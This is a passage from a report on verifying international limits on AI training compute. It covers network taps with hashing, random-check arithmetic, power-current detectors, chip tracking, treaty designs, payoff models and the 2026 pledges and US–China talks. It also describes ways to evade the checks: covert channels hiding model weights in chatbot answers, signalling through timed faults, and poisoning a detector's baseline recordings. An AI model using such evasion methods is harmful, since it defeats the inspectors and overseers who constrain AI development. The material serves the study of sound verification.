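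2. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.
3. The prover stores the original data and notes which prompts and answers went into each hash.
4. Later, the verifier picks a hash and challenges the prover to explain it.
5. The prover sends the matching records to a verification facility, which repeats the computation, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. The two hashes should be identical.

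Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet holds one token. Two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the prover has to supply both prompts for the facility to reproduce that hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the line carries nothing else. To generate the random header values, each party commits to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. As long as one party chose at random, the other cannot control the result.

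The hashes could still leak secrets if each covered too little text. A language model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every token in advance and match a single-token message to its hash. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

A matching hash shows that the declared computation could have produced the data that left the cluster, but not that the cluster did nothing else. If verified work accounts for nearly all the cluster's capacity, little is left for hidden work, but establishing this requires separate evidence of how busy the chips were. The design also relies on later facilities to repeat the computations and judge whether they were permitted.

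Cankaya and colleagues designed the device but did not build it. They report that a software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical datacentre link. Banks, stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components at full speed, so a prototype seems feasible. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build one in a few months.

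Storage looks affordable. In a worst-case estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard disks to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, which by the same estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a datacentre. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, because some customers pay AI companies not to keep their prompts. Storing data for less time would help, as would letting large customers keep their own records.

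### How many checks are enough

A verifier does not need to repeat everything, because random checks work here as they do for inspecting chips. If a fraction f of the work is undeclared and the verifier checks n random items, then:

chance of finding at least one undeclared item = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of work hidden | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

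The number of checks needed depends on what share of the computation is hidden, not on the size of the cluster. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up 7.9% of that, so 37 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

The verifier must sample from all the machines and all their working time. If it picked from the prover's own list of jobs, it would miss any work the prover left off. If the prover kept some chips in a building without taps, checks elsewhere would not find them.

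The verifier also has to choose each item independently and in a way the prover can't predict. If the hidden work runs on 1% of the servers and the verifier picks three servers and checks each 100 times, it has made 300 checks but has only a 3% chance of picking an affected server.

Finally, the formula assumes that a check always detects hidden work. If each check detects it only half the time, the probability that 300 checks catch it when 1% of the work is hidden falls from 95% to 78%.

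### When honest results do not match

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms against an honest prover. If 1% of honest re-runs fail to match, 300 checks will produce three mismatches on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

Mismatches can happen because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Accelerators may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same program can produce slightly different results.

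Baker and colleagues think inference can be repeated exactly. The prover would record its random settings and which prompts it processed together. It could also use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not matter, or machines that always calculate in the same order. Rare hardware errors should disappear when the facility repeats the calculation. For training, the facility may have to accept small differences, but some experiments suggest that these are much smaller than the differences cheating would cause.

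Any tolerance gives the prover room to hide information. Research that Cankaya and colleagues cite suggests about 0.1 bits per token could slip through an inference check. For 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

hidden channel = 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

The prover could hide a secret one-terabyte model in ordinary chatbot answers and send it out in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving customers and that the prover controls all the answers. Repeating the inference exactly would close this channel, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software designed to make that possible at scale.

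When a check produces an unexplained result, Baker and colleagues suggest asking the prover for an explanation, then investigating that part of the datacentre, and pausing a cluster only if serious doubts remain.

### Ways around the taps

A prover could also avoid the tapped cables by signalling through radio, power lines or temperature changes, or by having someone carry out a disk. The gateway device cannot detect or block any of these, so inspectors would also have to monitor the building.

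Some channels are very slow. For instance, a prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could send about 1,000 bits a day this way without exceeding the normal failure rate. A one-terabyte model would take millions of years to send at that speed. But 1,000 bits is enough for a short conclusion, so the prover could run a secret model inside the datacentre and send out only its answers to important questions.

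Power monitoring could reveal the secret work itself. Early attempts used software that learned from examples to tell training from inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which such software was 97% and 98% accurate. Detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some kinds of disguised training that were new to the software, though an additional test in one study raised it to at least 98%.

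Kimpson tried the reverse approach, recording the electric current of one Nvidia H200 while it was idle or performing declared inference, then having software flag anything that looked different. In a test, the software detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That would still be too many false alarms for the verifier to investigate individually. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. However, a large secret training run would affect thousands of chips at once. If false alarms were independent and lasted ten seconds each, only about 32 chips would be in alarm at any moment, so 5,000 simultaneous alarms would stand out.

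The reference recordings are a more serious weakness. The detector flags whatever exceeds a threshold set from recordings of permitted work, so a prover could secretly train during those recordings to raise the threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work, the detector missed every sample from one type of hidden training. It raised no extra alarms and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need to control the machine's software while making the recordings. Kimpson also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test a prover who adjusts the disguise to fool this detector.

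### Undeclared datacentres

None of these methods work in a building that the verifier does not know about. Epoch AI could not trace about 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of these to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A developer would need only 2.2% of the untraced chips to complete a 10²⁶ run in about a month. Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, but the records are far too incomplete to rule out a secret project.

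Smaller datacentres are harder to find. Satellite images distinguish a datacentre from other buildings mainly by its cooling equipment, and a small site needs less of it and employs fewer people who might reveal the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, finding hidden sites will become unworkable before the other parts of enforcement do. A state could also divide a run among several small sites.

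*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for datacentres. Suppose suppliers' records show that a country received 1,000,000 accelerators. Inspectors count 930,000 in declared datacentres and confirm that owners destroyed 40,000. The other 30,000 would take about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the country has to explain where they are.

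Tracking works best for new chips, because few companies make them. If inspectors track every chip from the factory, states can hide only the chips they already had when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not currently produce frontier AI chips, because a factory capable of making them would be too large and complex to hide.

Smuggled chips will be missing from the country's records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that police could pose as buyers or sellers to infiltrate smuggling networks, then share what they learn with the international verifiers. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might also lead inspectors to particular sites.

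At declared sites, inspectors could compare the building with its plans during construction, so that the owner cannot add a hidden room for more machines. At a suspected secret site, they would first need access, which a state might refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat that refusal as a violation.

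## Treaty proposals and voluntary pledges among rival developers

An inspection agreement binds only the states that have joined it. Researchers have drafted agreements that would limit computing power across rival states, but those states made much looser promises in 2026.

### The Pause Button proposal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for temporarily halting all training runs above a set size. According to the proposal, the system has three parts and would fail without any one of them.

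| Part | Main tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Operation caps, chip licences, fixed sets, model locking | Stop or slow the chips |
| Traceability | A global chip registry, ownership records, customer checks, tracking of chipmaking equipment | Find the chips and their users |
| Regulatory | Production quotas, export controls | Limit supply and give officials legal powers |

Under model locking, chips encrypt a model's weights during training. The developer can test the model but needs a key from an oversight body to run it elsewhere. This could delay a release but would not stop the developer from misusing the model in its own datacentre.

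Governments would set production quotas for advanced chips, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. Chipmakers would record every batch, and inspectors would compare the records with what each factory shipped.

The proposal mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible first ceiling for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a threshold for a cluster. About 101,000 H100s have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so a cluster of 100,000 would fall just under the threshold. At the chip speed assumed for the four operators, that cluster would reach the training ceiling in 2.9 days.

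The proposal suggests that a national regulator or treaty body set the rules for chip licences, an alliance of chip-producing countries set quotas, and a council under the G7, OECD or United Nations set export controls. It leaves open who could trigger a pause. A national regulator could act quickly but would control only its own country's licences, while a treaty body would need a voting rule that its members accepted.

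Once somebody had that power, a pause would reach the chips like this:

1. The authority announces the pause and stops renewing licences for the affected users.
2. Their chips shut down or slow drastically once their current allowance runs out.
3. Officials use the registry and operators' customer records to look for chips that are still working.
4. Governments seize illegal chips, fine their owners or cut off their supplies.

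The authority would need reliable customer records to keep renewing licences for hospitals and other users who were not training large models.

### Agreements built on FlexHEG

Aarne and Petrie consider two kinds of agreement that would use FlexHEG, the sealed monitoring hardware described earlier. The devices only prove what each party's chips have done in a verification-based agreement, but also block forbidden work in a ruleset-based one.

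| | Pause Button | Verification-based | Ruleset-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a violation | The authority withholds licences and governments impose penalties | The other parties retaliate, possibly by dropping their own limits | The device blocks the work |
| How a new pause begins | The authority stops renewing licences | Each state orders its own developers to stop | Enough parties sign a new rule |
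| How a state could leave | It finds a way around the licences or makes unlicensed chips | It stops complying and providing proof | It makes chips without the controls |

The third row shows the main advantage of a ruleset. A state that wanted to leave would have to build up a new stock of chips, which would give the others time to react. A verification-based agreement could collapse suddenly and set off a race to use every method it had forbidden.

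Aarne and Petrie still expect verification to be more stable, because the other parties can respond immediately to a violation. They make an exception for cases where a short violation could cause a catastrophe or give one state a decisive advantage. If checks ran almost continuously, the violator would have to succeed within hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025.

Rivals would also want different things in return for joining. A state that is behind in AI might demand a guarantee that the balance of power will not change, and it would have the most leverage while it is still strong in other ways. The leading state would prefer to keep its lead and promise not to threaten anyone, for example by agreeing not to develop technology that could disable another country's nuclear deterrent. That promise would be extremely hard to verify, because nobody knows which future inventions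 might break it.

### When keeping the limit pays

Suppose developers A and B have agreed to a cap, and nobody else can build frontier models. If both keep the cap, each gets a payoff of 1. If they race, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser gets 0, but any race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe that gives both −1. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that breaks the cap first has a 75% chance of winning, and if both break it together, each has a 50% chance.

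payoff from breaking first = 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.91

The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.24, 0.91 |
| **A breaks the cap** | 0.91, 0.24 | 0.58, 0.58 |

A does best by doing what B does, whether that is keeping the cap or breaking it. If B keeps the cap, A gets 1.00 by keeping it too and 0.91 by breaking it. A should keep the cap only if it is at least 79% sure that B will.

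The table assumes that B notices a violation and joins the race. If nobody could check, A could train in secret and build a longer lead. If that raised A's chance of winning to 95%, breaking the cap would be worth 1.18 to A when B kept it, and A would also do better by breaking it when B did. B would reason the same way, so both would race and get 0.58, although both would prefer the 1.00 they would get if both kept the cap.

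Verification changes the best choice if it reduces the first violator's chance of winning to about 81% or less. In this example, that would require inspectors to catch a secret run early enough about 68% of the time.

The figures of 1.5, 75% and 10% come from Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival states. The payoffs for losing and for catastrophe are added assumptions. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. With the payoffs above, 6% would be enough, but the agreement would fail if winning were worth more than about 1.6 times the balance of power. Some leaders may value winning more than that. President Trump has said that the United States must "win" the AI race and called the alternative "not acceptable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*.

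### An outsider with enough chips

Now suppose a third developer, C, never joined and has enough chips to train a model beyond the cap. If A and B keep the cap, C wins unless there is a catastrophe, so A's payoff falls from 1.00 to −0.10. If only A breaks the cap and competes with C on equal terms, A's payoff is 0.58. If B also breaks it and each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, A's payoff is 0.35. A should now break the cap whatever B does, even if it trusts B completely.

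The mere possibility that C exists can be enough to undermine the cap. Even if B is certain to keep the cap, A expects to do better by breaking it if A thinks there is more than an 11% chance that a capable outsider exists.

The number of chips an outsider needs to overtake the members depends on the cap. At the speed assumed for the four operators, an outsider would need 100,000 chips to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, but only 10,000 to exceed 10²⁵. A stricter cap may prevent more dangerous models among the members, but it also lets a smaller outsider overtake them.

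Aarne and Petrie propose registering older chips that lack the monitoring hardware and tracking new ones from the factory. They also discuss a "missing chips problem", in which a government claims to have lost some chips that it is secretly using. If those chips needed licences, the other parties could refuse to renew the licences, which would rebuild some confidence without proving who was lying. Small numbers of unregistered chips matter less if the agreement covers only the most powerful models.

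Supply controls cannot cut off chips to a state with its own chip factories. "China makes chips too," Trump said after meeting President Xi Jinping in November, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Even if Chinese chips stay well behind Nvidia's, China could use more of them, so a global cap would need China to join.

### The hardware is not ready

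The checks and automatic limits in these proposals vary greatly in maturity. Ansari reviewed publications from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI computing. The ratings use a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers |
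| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Metering on the chip |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Bandwidth limits built into chips |

Ansari compared the mechanisms with four uses: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, treaties among many states, and self-regulation by companies. Ansari found that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. They include metering on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement built into hardware. A national regulator can start with billing records because it can order cloud companies to hand them over and punish false reports, but a rival state has no such power over those companies.

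The estimate mentioned earlier, of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, totals five and a half to eight years. If chip makers had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, enough controlled chips would be in use by some point between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, in which case persuading a few manufacturers to add the controls would no longer be enough.

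These ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work. Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed and could not count secret company or government prototypes. The estimate covers only engineering and production, so slow negotiations could add years to it.

### What rivals promised in 2026

The pledges developers made in 2026 avoided this problem because they did not require new chips. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

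An evaluator inside a company could learn about a dangerous training run long before an inspector who sees only power readings. But the pledges gave evaluators at one company no control over the other, and either company could withdraw. The pledges also don't cover other developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

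On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included more rivals than the earlier pledges. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. An auditor can only check a company against the rules that apply to it, and the accord has no reported limit on computing power.

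The US and Chinese governments also began a regular exchange on AI that month. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The fact sheet does not define "incident".

The table compares these steps with the proposals. A shared gate means that several rivals jointly decide whether a computation may run.

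| Step in 2026 | Compute limit | Shared gate | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | None reported | None reported | Evaluators inside each company |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | An external auditor |
| US–China dialogue, September | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen talks, November | None announced | None announced | None announced |

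### The November talks in Shenzhen

Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to share ways of testing AI systems and to create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help the two sides agree on which models are dangerous but would not limit anyone's computing power.

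Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the United States and China would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military operations without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, described in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, included a promise of more cooperation on AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control",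 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to define a "major" operation and decide how much human involvement was enough. Computing records could not show whether the involvement was enough, because a chip's meter does not record whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it.

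Chips were the obvious thing to bargain over. According to the Los Angeles Times, US officials said export controls were not negotiable, while Daniel Remler of CNAS called the controls the main obstacle to China's progress in AI. The remote-access rule had appeared only days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China has less reason to accept a compute limit if doing so won't give it better access to chips.

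### Competition law

Developers might prefer to agree on limits without waiting for governments, but this could be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as illegal without considering its benefits. A court might examine the effects of a cap on training runs more closely, since the cap restricts an input to research rather than output. But if the cap delayed new products, a customer or a smaller competitor could argue that the companies had formed a cartel.

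Good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected a general exception for dangerous goods and services. Informal approval from officials does not help much either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Court held that a price-fixing scheme was not made legal because government officials knew about it or even encouraged it.

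European Union law specifically restricts agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", with exceptions for those that benefit consumers enough and meet other conditions. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also restricts agreements between competitors that limit output or hold back new technology.

The safest remedy is for a government to set the limit. Companies that follow a law do not need to agree on anything with their competitors, and US law generally protects joint lobbying for such a law. Under the Pause Button proposal, governments would decide the chip quotas.

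Companies that want to move sooner can ask the US Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but a favourable letter does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve and supervise some voluntary agreements for national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement have a legal defence against antitrust claims. It is uncertain whether an AI limit would qualify, and a US exemption would not protect the companies in Europe or China.

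The 2026 pledges carry less legal risk because Anthropic and OpenAI can each admit evaluators without agreeing on how much to train. Amodei's second step, coordinating on the pace of progress, is much closer to what competition law forbids.

### Objections to a global regime

The Trump administration objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

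Supporters of a treaty reply that states have accepted intrusive rules before. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined. Most gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. But the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas an AI limit would have to restrict the strongest competitors. The treaty also didn't stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later built a bomb.

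The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model, because its ban applies equally to all 193 members. A member that suspects another of violating the ban can request a surprise inspection, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles. But governments and businesses would lose more by giving up AI chips, which are much more useful to them than chemical weapons.

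A global authority that can stop dangerous training could also abuse that power to stop a political opponent's company or a rival country's research. Aarne and Petrie answer that the controls should cover only specialised AI chips, never personal phones or computers. They would require several states to approve new rules, and they suggest that members write protections against abuse into national law. A verification-based agreement carries less risk because it gives no one a new way to switch off chips, and owners always know what they are proving. An owner could refuse an improper request, although its rivals might take the refusal as a sign of cheating.

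Finally, AI may change too quickly for a treaty to keep up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts meet regularly to revise the compute threshold, lowering it when a new model matches an older one's test results with less computation. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a new law. Rivals would probably find it harder to agree on changes, since each one could help one side more than another.

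Lowering the threshold would also make outsiders more dangerous. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years. An outsider could exceed the lower cap in a month with about 1,250 chips.
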